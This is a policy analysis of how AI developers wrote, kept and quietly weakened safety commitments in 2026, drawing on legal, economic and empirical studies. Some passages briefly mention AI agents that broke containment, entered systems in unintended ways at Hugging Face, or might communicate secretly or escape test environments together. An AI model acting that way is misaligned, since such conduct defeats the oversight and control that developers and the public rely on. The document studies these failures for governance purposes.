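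Anthropic told Reuters that the draft put its June framework into legal form. The procedure would also make it harder for the government to repeat what it did that June, when Anthropic suspended its best models for nearly three weeks. No public evidence shows that Anthropic chose the terms for that reason. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. That bill would also let the government halt dangerous models, and senators had drafted another on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

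An international text followed on 9 November, when the Canadian government published the Paris call for AI safety and security. The text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Signatories agreed to work towards a common approach to risk management, a public collection of comparable risk assessments, and early warnings of serious cyber incidents and failures of control. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, supported the content but said such statements fail without regulators to follow them up.

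Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere endorsed the call. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the call lacked several critical participants, and smaller countries joining later would not change that.

### The December deadlines and the Dumfries House Principles

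On 3 December the six signatories of the Accord met members of the administration's AI task force and set dates. CNA (2026) lists them from a White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

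The dates make the Accord more precise, though its wording on the board review is weaker than the rest. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

The next day, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts international conferences, published the Dumfries House Principles. Work on them began at a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland on 17 September. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten principles. One calls for rigorous tests of abilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm. Another keeps people responsible for decisions to kill, to convict or to deny someone medical care or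 freedom. Others concern jobs, education and the fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The document does not try to prescribe a system of regulation, and a company could endorse all ten principles without changing how it tests its models.

### Documented links and coincidences of timing

The sources support the Hugging Face breach as the cause of some of the texts that followed it, but not all.

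| Text | Cause on record | Possible cause that rests on timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety changes, August | The Hugging Face attack | Fear of new laws |
| OpenAI's incident reports, September | Its stated wish to give outsiders evidence | The coming exposure of the Medicare breach |
| Planned Standards Authority | Complaints about ad hoc government action, then the failure of the draft order | The Hugging Face attack |
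| The Accord | OpenAI's cancelled release, according to Fladgate | The summer's incidents and the bills in Congress |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Its June framework | The suspension of its models in June |
| Paris call | Its stated concern about risks that cross borders | The summer's incidents |
| Accord deadlines, December | The promises in the Accord | The coming change of control in Congress |
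| Dumfries House Principles | The king's September meeting | OpenAI's disclosures the day before that meeting |

The reason a company gives for writing a norm down isn't necessarily the main one, since companies usually give the reason that reflects best on them. Timing can also rule out some causes. Anthropic's framework came a month before the breach, so the breach cannot explain it. OpenAI's six disclosures cannot explain why the king invited AI executives to Scotland, because hosts do not arrange such a meeting overnight.

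Amodei's essay is the best link between the breach and the later texts. He cited the attack and called for outside evaluators, OpenAI responded with a matching promise, and the Accord included independent evaluation less than three weeks later. We lack an account from inside the White House talks of who proposed independent evaluation and why.

### Learning from failure, or writing convenient rules

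On the first reading, developers learned from what went wrong. The Accord's first layer mentions models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which is what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI published cases that outsiders had not known about, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused valuable work during the year. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures in September, so each had a practical reason to improve its controls.

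On the second reading, the companies wrote rules that suited them. Under the Accord, they choose their own auditors and work out the standards together. Anthropic's draft bill would replace state rules with a federal law that sets a very high threshold for stopping a model. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused damage or deaths on that scale. But the threshold concerns imminent risk, so a judge could in theory stop a model before it hurt anyone.

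Anthropic's position on state law does not settle the matter either. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", and its draft would then have overridden some of their rules. These positions are consistent if the draft counts as a strong law, but Bullock's comparison with the FRONTIER Act gives some reason to doubt that it does.

The learning account better explains what the new texts cover, because their subjects closely match the failures of 2026. Self-interest better explains the weak enforcement, though not completely. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body under federal oversight, but the administration failed to agree on one. A company can sincerely want to prevent another breach and still prefer to judge its own efforts.

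### Evidence that would separate the two readings

If the companies publish the minimum internal standards due on 31 January 2027, the standards will give an early indication of why the companies wrote them. A developer that had learned from Hugging Face would probably require tests of whether many agents can communicate in secret or get out of a test environment together, while one that mainly wanted a convenient text would be more likely to restate its existing controls.

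Comparing companies would also help distinguish learning from political pressure. If learning was the main cause, OpenAI should have changed its rules most, and mainly in the areas where its agents failed. If all six signatories adopt similar wording regardless of their own incidents, political pressure is a better explanation. The comparison is imperfect because at least four of the six have had containment failures, and Nvidia's main business is selling chips.

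Drafts and lobbying records could show what companies wanted when they weren't speaking publicly. If a company had asked for a stricter audit clause in the Accord, or had supported the parts of the FRONTIER Act that would constrain it most, that would be evidence for learning. Private efforts to remove those parts would be evidence against it.

The number of reported incidents is a poor guide, because a company that monitors its agents better will find more incidents. A company's response to a costly finding would be better evidence. Suppose an outside auditor tells a board committee in 2027 that the controls on a nearly finished model do not work, while a competitor is about to launch. If the company delays the model and publishes the finding, it is giving up revenue to follow the rule. If it replaces the auditor or narrows the next audit, the second reading becomes much more convincing.

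## Why some norms stay unwritten

The six companies that signed the Accord in September 2026 promised controls and audits, but they made no joint promise about the pace of development or about how to train models that reason in text. Economists and legal scholars have explained similar gaps in farming, manufacturing and other fields. Their work suggests five reasons a norm might stay unwritten: outsiders cannot check compliance, the right decision depends on judgement, a promise creates legal risk, competition law discourages agreements between rivals, or the group is small enough to manage without a written rule. Critics of the industry say, more simply, that companies do not want the rule.

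### Promises that outsiders cannot check

A court can enforce a contract only if it can find out whether somebody broke it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, study agreements that courts cannot enforce for this reason. In their model, a supplier and a customer can both see how good a product is, but neither could prove it to a judge. The customer promises a bonus for high quality, and keeps that promise only if future dealings with the supplier are worth more than the money saved by breaking it.

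Economists call this a relational contract, and its terms can be quite exact. Baker and colleagues avoid the word "implicit" because it suggests vagueness, but the parties often need to understand clearly what they owe each other.

The norm against grading a model's chain of thought only partly fits this theory. Outsiders cannot see what a developer's graders receive, so a court would struggle to enforce a contract about it. But a relational contract also requires that the parties can observe each other's conduct, and rival developers cannot. OpenAI did not know about its own lapses until it built a detector, so Anthropic could hardly have punished it for them before then.

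This helps explain why no developer is known to have asked another for a binding promise on the subject, but it does less to explain why none appears to have put the norm into its own safety framework. Companies do publish promises that outsiders cannot check, such as those on the security of model weights, which eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared cover. Checking may also become easier, because an evaluator working inside OpenAI could ask to see the detector's results.

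### An illustration with two developers

An example with invented figures shows why writing a norm down may not change behaviour by itself. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to avoid a risky training method. Avoiding it subtracts 3 from that developer's own result and adds 2 to both developers' results, because an accident at either company would hurt both. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

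| | B restrains | B does not restrain |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not restrain | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Developers A and B each get 1 if both show restraint and 0 if neither does. But whatever B does, A gains 1 by not showing restraint. A gets 2 instead of 1 if B shows restraint, and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so without some further incentive neither shows restraint.

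Now suppose A and B write the norm down and sign it. The figures in the table stay the same, so breaking the promise is still worth 1. Signing changes A's decision only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 1. If B or a regulator has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a breach, the penalty must be above 5, which is more than the loss from restraint. If the chance is 50 per cent, a penalty above 2 is enough.

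The penalty for breaking the promise can be the loss of future cooperation, as in a relational contract. Suppose A and B face the same choice with each new model, and each will permanently stop restraining itself if it catches the other breaking the promise. Each later round of mutual restraint is worth 1. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, A will keep the promise only if it expects more than five further rounds on average. A developer that believes the next model will decide the race expects almost no further rounds, so the threat does little to deter it.

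Baker and colleagues also point out that a relational contract may become impossible to sustain when the parties have a good enough alternative to fall back on. If A and B each got 0.5 without restraint, instead of 0, a later round of cooperation would be worth only 0.5 more than the alternative. A would then need to expect more than ten further rounds.

Writing a norm down can still help indirectly. A published promise makes it easier for staff and journalists to recognise a breach, and a statute can add a fine. The illustration leaves out the public, which also benefits when developers are careful and so has a reason to want a larger penalty than A and B would choose. It also leaves out managers' convictions, which may have played a part in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work although no published rule clearly required it.

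### Decisions that depend on judgement

Experienced people often recognise a problem before they can explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. A red-teamer may pursue a model's odd answer because it resembles a failure she saw two years earlier, and a prewritten list of required tests would probably not have covered that case.

Lawmakers have a similar problem when they choose between a rule, which fixes in advance what people must do, and a standard, which leaves much of that to be worked out later. A rule might limit a factory to a certain amount of a chemical in its waste water, while a standard might forbid "unreasonable" pollution. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. People are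 also more likely to do what the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

A rule is worth drafting when the same decision comes up often. OpenAI's practice in 2026 fits this pattern. Security alerts are frequent and fairly similar, and OpenAI gave its staff a 30-minute limit for dealing with them. It seldom has to decide whether to halt work on all its most capable models, and it left that decision to managers.

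Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple, and a standard can produce complicated rulings. The complexity of AI is therefore not enough reason to leave a norm open, and the better reason is that nobody yet knows what the right conduct will be.

Every leading developer accepts some version of the norm that a developer should not release a model until it is safe enough, but none has published a complete set of conditions for deciding when any future model meets that standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) accepts that detailed promises may be inappropriate for more capable systems, because developers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. It proposes that the developer write down its reasoning about each model instead.

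Their safety case has four parts, which they sketch for an imaginary model:

- **Objective:** the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million.
- **Argument:** the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, even if it tries.
- **Evidence:** test results, reports by outside red-teamers, and forecasts of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities.
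- **Scope:** the case covers a particular form of access and allows for a year of expected improvements, after which the developer must prepare a new one.

A reviewer can dispute any step of such an argument, for example by accepting the test results but rejecting the forecast. This is harder when a company has announced only that its managers considered the model safe.

Safety cases began in industries such as energy and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question fixed design rules. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Buhl and colleagues also say nobody yet knows how to reliably show that much more capable AI systems are safe. The figure of one in ten million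 is far more precise than any test of a current model could support.

The need for judgement therefore explains why written norms about release remain vague, but it hardly justifies leaving them unwritten, because a company can promise to explain its decision without promising what the decision will be. The EU Code of Practice already requires signatories to justify accepting a model's risks. This requirement is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and the work of interpreting it falls largely on the developer. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with this regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for companies that can afford large legal departments.

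### Legal exposure

A company's lawyers may advise it not to promise anything that others could use against it in court. The US Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that misleads consumers, including by breaking a public promise. People harmed by a model could cite the developer's policy as evidence that the developer knew what level of care was required. California's SB 53 adds a fine for large developers that fail to follow their published frameworks.

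SB 53 does not require developers to promise to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, so a cautious lawyer would leave that promise out of the framework. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause soon after the law took effect. The timing is consistent with legal caution, although the company gave other reasons.

The size of the fine fits much less well. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. Fines for a hundred violations would total at most 0.5 per cent.

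The expected cost is lower still, because the state might never learn of a breach. If the Attorney General had a 20 per cent chance of discovering and proving one, the expected fine would be $200,000. The same developer earns about $55 million a day. If breaking the promise let it launch a day earlier, a 0.4 per cent increase in that day's revenue would cover the expected fine. The fine alone is too small to change whether a large company keeps or abandons a promise.

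Other legal consequences could be much more expensive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek orders that change how a company operates, and these commonly last twenty years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue, to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order by deceiving users about their control over personal information. A company worried about this risk has a reason to avoid exact public promises, whatever California's maximum fine is.

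Victims of an accident could sue for negligence under ordinary law, with no fixed $1 million cap on what they could recover. If a model contributed to a disaster, a written promise that the company had ignored might be some of the strongest evidence against it.

Staying silent would not necessarily protect the company, because courts may measure it against industry practice anyway. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts can also demand more than common practice. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found the tugboat at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer could likewise be negligent for omitting a cheap precaution that neither it nor its rivals had promised to take.

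Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. They rely partly on research in the nuclear industry, where interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers supported the view that thorough records of safety management can lower legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. That industry is heavily regulated and has a legal cap on liability for accidents, so the evidence may not fully apply to AI. The argument also depends on the company following its own written procedures, because a record of warnings that managers overlooked helps a plaintiff.

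Breaking a safety pledge can hurt a company's reputation before any court gets involved. Google faced no fine when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, but lawmakers and journalists could cite its earlier pledges against it. Exact promises make such criticism easier, so a company has a reason to use loose wording even where it has little to fear from the law.

Stelling and colleagues found vague pause clauses in 2025, before California could fine companies under SB 53. Fear of that fine therefore cannot have been the main cause of the vagueness. Broader worries about lawsuits and embarrassment are a more convincing explanation, and they apply most strongly to exact promises that a company doubts it can keep.

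### Agreements between competitors

Competition law creates a different problem, because it restricts what rivals may agree on even when they all want to. Under the Sherman Act, American courts generally treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal without considering whether it had any benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat the delay as a limit on output.

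AI companies that agreed to slow down together could not count on safety as an antitrust defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to slow down AI development would rest on a similar claim, that competition makes developers careless.

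Keeping such an agreement unwritten would not make it legal. Courts can infer a conspiracy from meetings, messages and behaviour. A company may slow down on its own because it expects its rivals to do the same, but inviting them to join is legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with inviting a competitor to collude, over remarks its chief executive made on a public call with analysts. A chief executive who announces that his company will pause if a named rival does might worry about a similar charge.

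Antitrust law affects which norms developers write down together. The Frontier Model Forum's members have an agreement on sharing technical warnings, which pose little antitrust risk, but no comparable agreement exists on the pace of development. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver suggests that he considers the legal risk real.

Disagreement among the companies that signed the Accord may also explain why they have no agreement on pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly criticised calls for a slowdown, so the companies would probably have disagreed even with a waiver. If the government granted a waiver and they still wrote no agreement on pace, disagreement would become the better explanation.

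Competition law also places few limits on the rules a company writes for itself. Without consulting OpenAI, Anthropic can publish a rule that limits how quickly it scales up its own models. The problem also wouldn't arise in the same way if Congress set the pace, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. The risk is specific to private agreements, which may be one reason both Anthropic and OpenAI had turned to proposals for common legal or industry limits by December 2026.

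### Neighbours who do without the law

Some groups have little need for written rules. In 1982 the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and other landowners in Shasta County, in rural northern California, about what they did when cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land. He chose the county because its legal rules varied from place to place (Ellickson 1986, *Of Coase and Cattle*). The owner of the cattle was liable for the damage in "closed range", but in "open range" was generally not liable for accidental trespass on unfenced land.

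The difference in law had no visible effect on how neighbours settled disputes. Nearly everyone believed that owners should control their animals, whatever the law said. They expected a landowner who found a stray to telephone its owner and help return it, and the owner to apologise and fetch it quickly. Neighbours put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's cattle but turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

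The landowners punished people who broke the norm in escalating steps, starting with gossip. Gossip once led a rancher to apologize for being rude when he collected his cattle. Some landowners went on to threaten the animals, and a few carried out the threat. They almost never sued, and in most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over stray livestock.

Ellickson attributes this largely to continuing ties among the landowners, who shared water, fences and a volunteer fire department. Most expected to keep dealing with one another for many years. A rancher who cheated a neighbour over grazing could lose help with something else.

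The system worked badly against one large rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He let his cattle roam and did not care what his neighbours thought. They complained to the county cattlemen's association, hoping he would at least value the opinion of other ranchers, but he did not care about that either. One neighbour sued him for $750 and settled for $300 plus $100 in legal fees, which Ellis's insurer paid. The same neighbour led a campaign to change the legal status of the land where Ellis grazed his cattle. The campaign failed, but it shows how someone who ignores an unwritten norm can create demand for a written rule.

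The leading AI developers resemble the ranchers in some ways. They are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and their staff often know each other. The norm that best fits this comparison is letting a rival's researchers test a model for safety, which Anthropic and OpenAI both appealed to during their commercial dispute in 2025. If one company refused, the other would notice at once and could refuse in return, so neither needs a regulator to enforce the norm.

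Other AI norms lack those advantages. OpenAI cannot see a breach inside Anthropic's training process the way a farmer can see a neighbour's cow in his field. Developers also compete for the same customers, while one rancher's success did not usually hurt his neighbours. A developer with little interest in testing other companies' models loses nothing when they deny it access, much as Ellis lost nothing he valued when his neighbours gossiped.

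Larger groups have done worse even with a written promise. Some of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge did not produce the safety policies it called for. Many of them had few dealings with one another, and the pledge set no penalty. A group like that needs someone to check compliance, because its members lack the information and continuing ties to do it themselves.

Even where a small group enforces its norms well, outsiders may not benefit. Posner's *Law, economics, and inefficient norms* (1996) describes a well-known hypothesis that efficient norms emerge in close-knit groups whose members are well informed and similarly endowed, provided that their cooperation does not harm others. *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review in Reason of Ellickson's later book, describes Ellickson's central thesis as concerning the welfare of the group's own members. The condition that others not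 be harmed is a serious difficulty for AI, because a shared habit of keeping break-ins quiet might suit every developer and leave the public less able to protect itself.

### Unwritable or unwanted

Sceptics can reply that companies call a norm impossible to write down when they would rather not be bound by it. Several norms that once seemed too difficult to write down were later codified, which supports the sceptics' view.

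Government testing of AI models posed practical problems, but they took only months to overcome once both sides wanted to. In April 2024, Anthropic's Jack Clark called such testing very difficult to carry out. By November, two government institutes had jointly tested one of Anthropic's models.

The time allowed for such tests followed a similar course. The UK government gave no number in 2023, while President Trump's order of June 2026 set a maximum of 30 days. Nobody is known to have worked out in the meantime how long a proper test takes, so the negotiators could have chosen a number in 2023, as they did in 2026.

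Terms for publication changed even faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reportedly sought strict control over evaluators' reports, then gave up a veto within about ten days. Trade secrets had not become easier to protect in that time, so the change is better evidence that Anthropic became more willing to give up control than that it found a new way to protect them.

These examples are biased, however, because they include only norms that somebody eventually managed to write, and those may have been the easier ones. Some norms also become easier to write as technology improves. OpenAI could not have reliably promised to keep graders away from its models' reasoning before it could detect accidental breaches. Writing a norm too early can also commit everyone to a poor test.

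People can write down a norm before it is complete. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union that still had important gaps, which the two sides covered with informal agreements. A developer that cannot define every circumstance in which it would pause could still commit to pausing in the clear ones.

It is therefore useful to check whether a company has written down the easy part. The chain-of-thought norm takes only a sentence to state, and OpenAI has already stated it in its initial guidelines. Safety frameworks therefore cannot be omitting the norm because it is hard to word, and competition law does not prevent a company from adopting the rule alone. Companies might fear breaching it by accident, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done several times, but promising to check for exposure and report what they find would reduce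 that risk considerably.

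## What happens to a norm after it is written

Once a developer publishes a promise, outsiders can compare it with the company's conduct, its rivals' promises and later versions of the same text. Researchers have made all three comparisons and found that companies keep their promises unevenly, promise much less than their peers have shown to be possible, and usually weaken the promises they revise.

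### Keeping the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that made the 2023 commitments, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report vulnerabilities. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it did what the question described.

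The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The lowest scores were for securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but 23 per cent in its results. The two averages differ only because the abstract's figure counts Palantir, a data analysis company, as scoring zero for weight security, while the detailed table gives it full marks.

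A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks.

The scoring also required a lot of interpretation. Two researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of them before discussing their answers. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vaguely worded commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

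The scores also cannot show whether signing changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not score companies before they signed, or companies that never signed. For example, OpenAI earned points for red-teaming, but it had brought in outside red-teamers a year before the White House asked.

### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on what companies promise, without checking whether the companies keep those promises. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

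They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80 per cent for outside audits and 10 for board oversight, while another scores 10 and 60. The two companies average 45 and 35, but a company that copied the better promise in each area would average 70. Across all 65 criteria, the combined score was 54 per cent, three times the median company's score.

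The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best of its peers' work would score 75 per cent and the median was 20. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal audits for decades, so AI companies could adopt these without waiting for new research. In risk analysis, the same copying would score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, an omission that is hard to explain by a lack of methods.

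Stelling and colleagues used demanding criteria, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company does 18 per cent of what is necessary. They also judged whether a promise was present, not whether it would work, so a company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if it had set that threshold far too high. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

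### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions of the same frameworks, from the seven developers that had published at least two versions. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result.

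Of the existing commitments, 306 changed materially between versions. Developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of these, or 75 per cent. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and without these mixed cases the share falls to 70 per cent. The 230 commitments were about 43 per cent of the 536 in the older versions. Developers also added 173 commitments, which these percentages exclude.

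Unlike some other companies, Meta and Google DeepMind each strengthened more of their existing commitments than they weakened when they revised their frameworks in April 2026.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu then checked how much a reader could learn about a revision from the developer's own account of it, such as a change log or announcement. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes, including additions.

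| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, and in which direction | 140 | Meta stated that its response to "high" risk had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Only the general subject of the change | 134 | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, but not that reviews would be less frequent |
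| Nothing about the change | 118 | OpenAI did not mention that its promise to keep enabling outside research and government access had become discretionary |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. On the strict reading, these include the 134 changes for which the account gives only the general subject and the 118 it does not mention at all, so the rate is 252 out of 392, or 64 per cent. On the lenient reading, they include only the 118 unmentioned changes, and the rate is 30 per cent.

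Long explanations did little to show readers what had changed. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but on the strict reading 58 of the 86 material changes were silent. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, was more informative. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two prose accounts left two unidentified. Zhu's list of revisions shows that Anthropic did not redline version 3.0, its largest revision, although one passage in his paper implies that it has redlined every revision since version 2.2.

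An earlier change to Anthropic's pause pledge also went unannounced. In October 2024, the company replaced the pledge with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could yet provide. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of that revision.

Developers were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as of a strengthened one, but less likely to make clear how they had changed it. On the strict reading, which requires the change itself to be clear, they did not disclose 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which requires only a mention of the subject, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent.

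The main limit of these figures is that no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu wrote the coding rules, made the first decisions with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and settled disputed cases himself. Claude models also did all the reliability checks, although Anthropic's policies were among the documents he studied. Two of them coded a sample of fifty cases and agreed closely with Zhu on which commitments had changed, but much less on whether the developer had announced the changes. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the 0.667 commonly required for even tentative conclusions.

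The lenient rate is the least reliable result, because it fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, and the share of weakenings from 77 to 75 per cent. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether a strict rate of 64 per cent is unusual.

### Vaguer wording

Numbers make a promise easy to check, but several developers have removed the numbers from theirs. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 of its framework compares progress only with "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI used to require that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. In June 2026 it replaced that figure with general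 criteria for acceptable risk.

An earlier revision by xAI shows why the timing of such changes matters. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July, with results on cyber tests above those thresholds, and published a final framework without them in August. The final framework also says that xAI "may" notify law enforcement in some circumstances, where the draft committed it to doing so "immediately". The sequence does not prove that xAI made these changes because of Grok 4, but someone who read only the final text would not know that the model had crossed any threshold.

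A developer can have a good reason to remove a number. For example, it may be impossible to measure reliably whether AI progress has reached twice its earlier rate, and a bad measure can give false comfort. If that was Google DeepMind's reason, it could have said so in its announcement, and readers could have judged whether the new wording was an improvement.

### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

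A developer can also move a promise to another document. Anthropic published the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect. Since then it has had both its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and this separate framework, which closely follows the statute's wording on revisions.

Zhu traced what happened to Anthropic's plans for security audits. In version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling to see whether controls worked, and tests by well-known experts. Version 3.0 left the plans out. Their nearest equivalent is a general statement in the July 2026 compliance framework that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic did not connect the policy to the framework.

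Moving a promise from a voluntary policy into the document written for SB 53 could make it easier to enforce, but the promise may lose detail in the move. Promises left only in the voluntary policy also become easier to treat as optional. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the first compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. At that point, Anthropic's fuller set of promises was in the document less likely to be legally binding.

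The compliance framework has changed too. Anthropic revised its tiers in all four risk categories in March 2026, and its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons in June. It lists these changes in a change log, mostly explaining that the new versions better match its view of the threats. But by the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders could not check whether the thresholds had become stricter or looser.

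The evidence for this effect comes mostly from one company's documents. Zhu found only eight commitments across the industry that had moved to a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework, but Zhu did not check it for moved commitments because OpenAI published it more than a year after the revision he traced.

### Compliance in form only

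An organisation can adopt a policy that outsiders want to see while barely changing its daily work, which sociologists call symbolic compliance. Researchers could measure the results in a well-known case from the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's main American trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme of written principles and codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety.

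Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the US government. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. King and Lenox attributed the programme's weakness to its lack of explicit penalties. The comparison gives no sign that the programme's codes worked, but because companies chose whether to join, it cannot show that membership itself slowed reductions. The industry association later required members to obtain independent certification.

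Like the early Responsible Care programme, the White House commitments of 2023 and the Accord set no penalty for members that fall short. The Accord does require an outside auditor or evaluator, which the early programme lacked. More importantly, chemical plants reported their emissions every year, while no comparable figure exists for AI safety. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that AI companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because standard external audits do not exist.

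There is little direct evidence of symbolic compliance among AI developers. Wang and colleagues give two possible examples. Salesforce counted its reward programme for reporting security flaws towards its White House commitments without specifying that the programme covered AI systems. Meta counted publicly released documents as sharing information with other companies and governments. xAI's failure was simpler. It released Grok 4 without a model card, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

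Staff interviews and surveys offer some indirect support. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that guidelines and toolkits had become more common, but that staff often lacked the training and organisational support to use them well. The studies cover subjects such as fairness and privacy as well as safety, so they provide little evidence about frontier developers specifically.

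### Drift without bad faith

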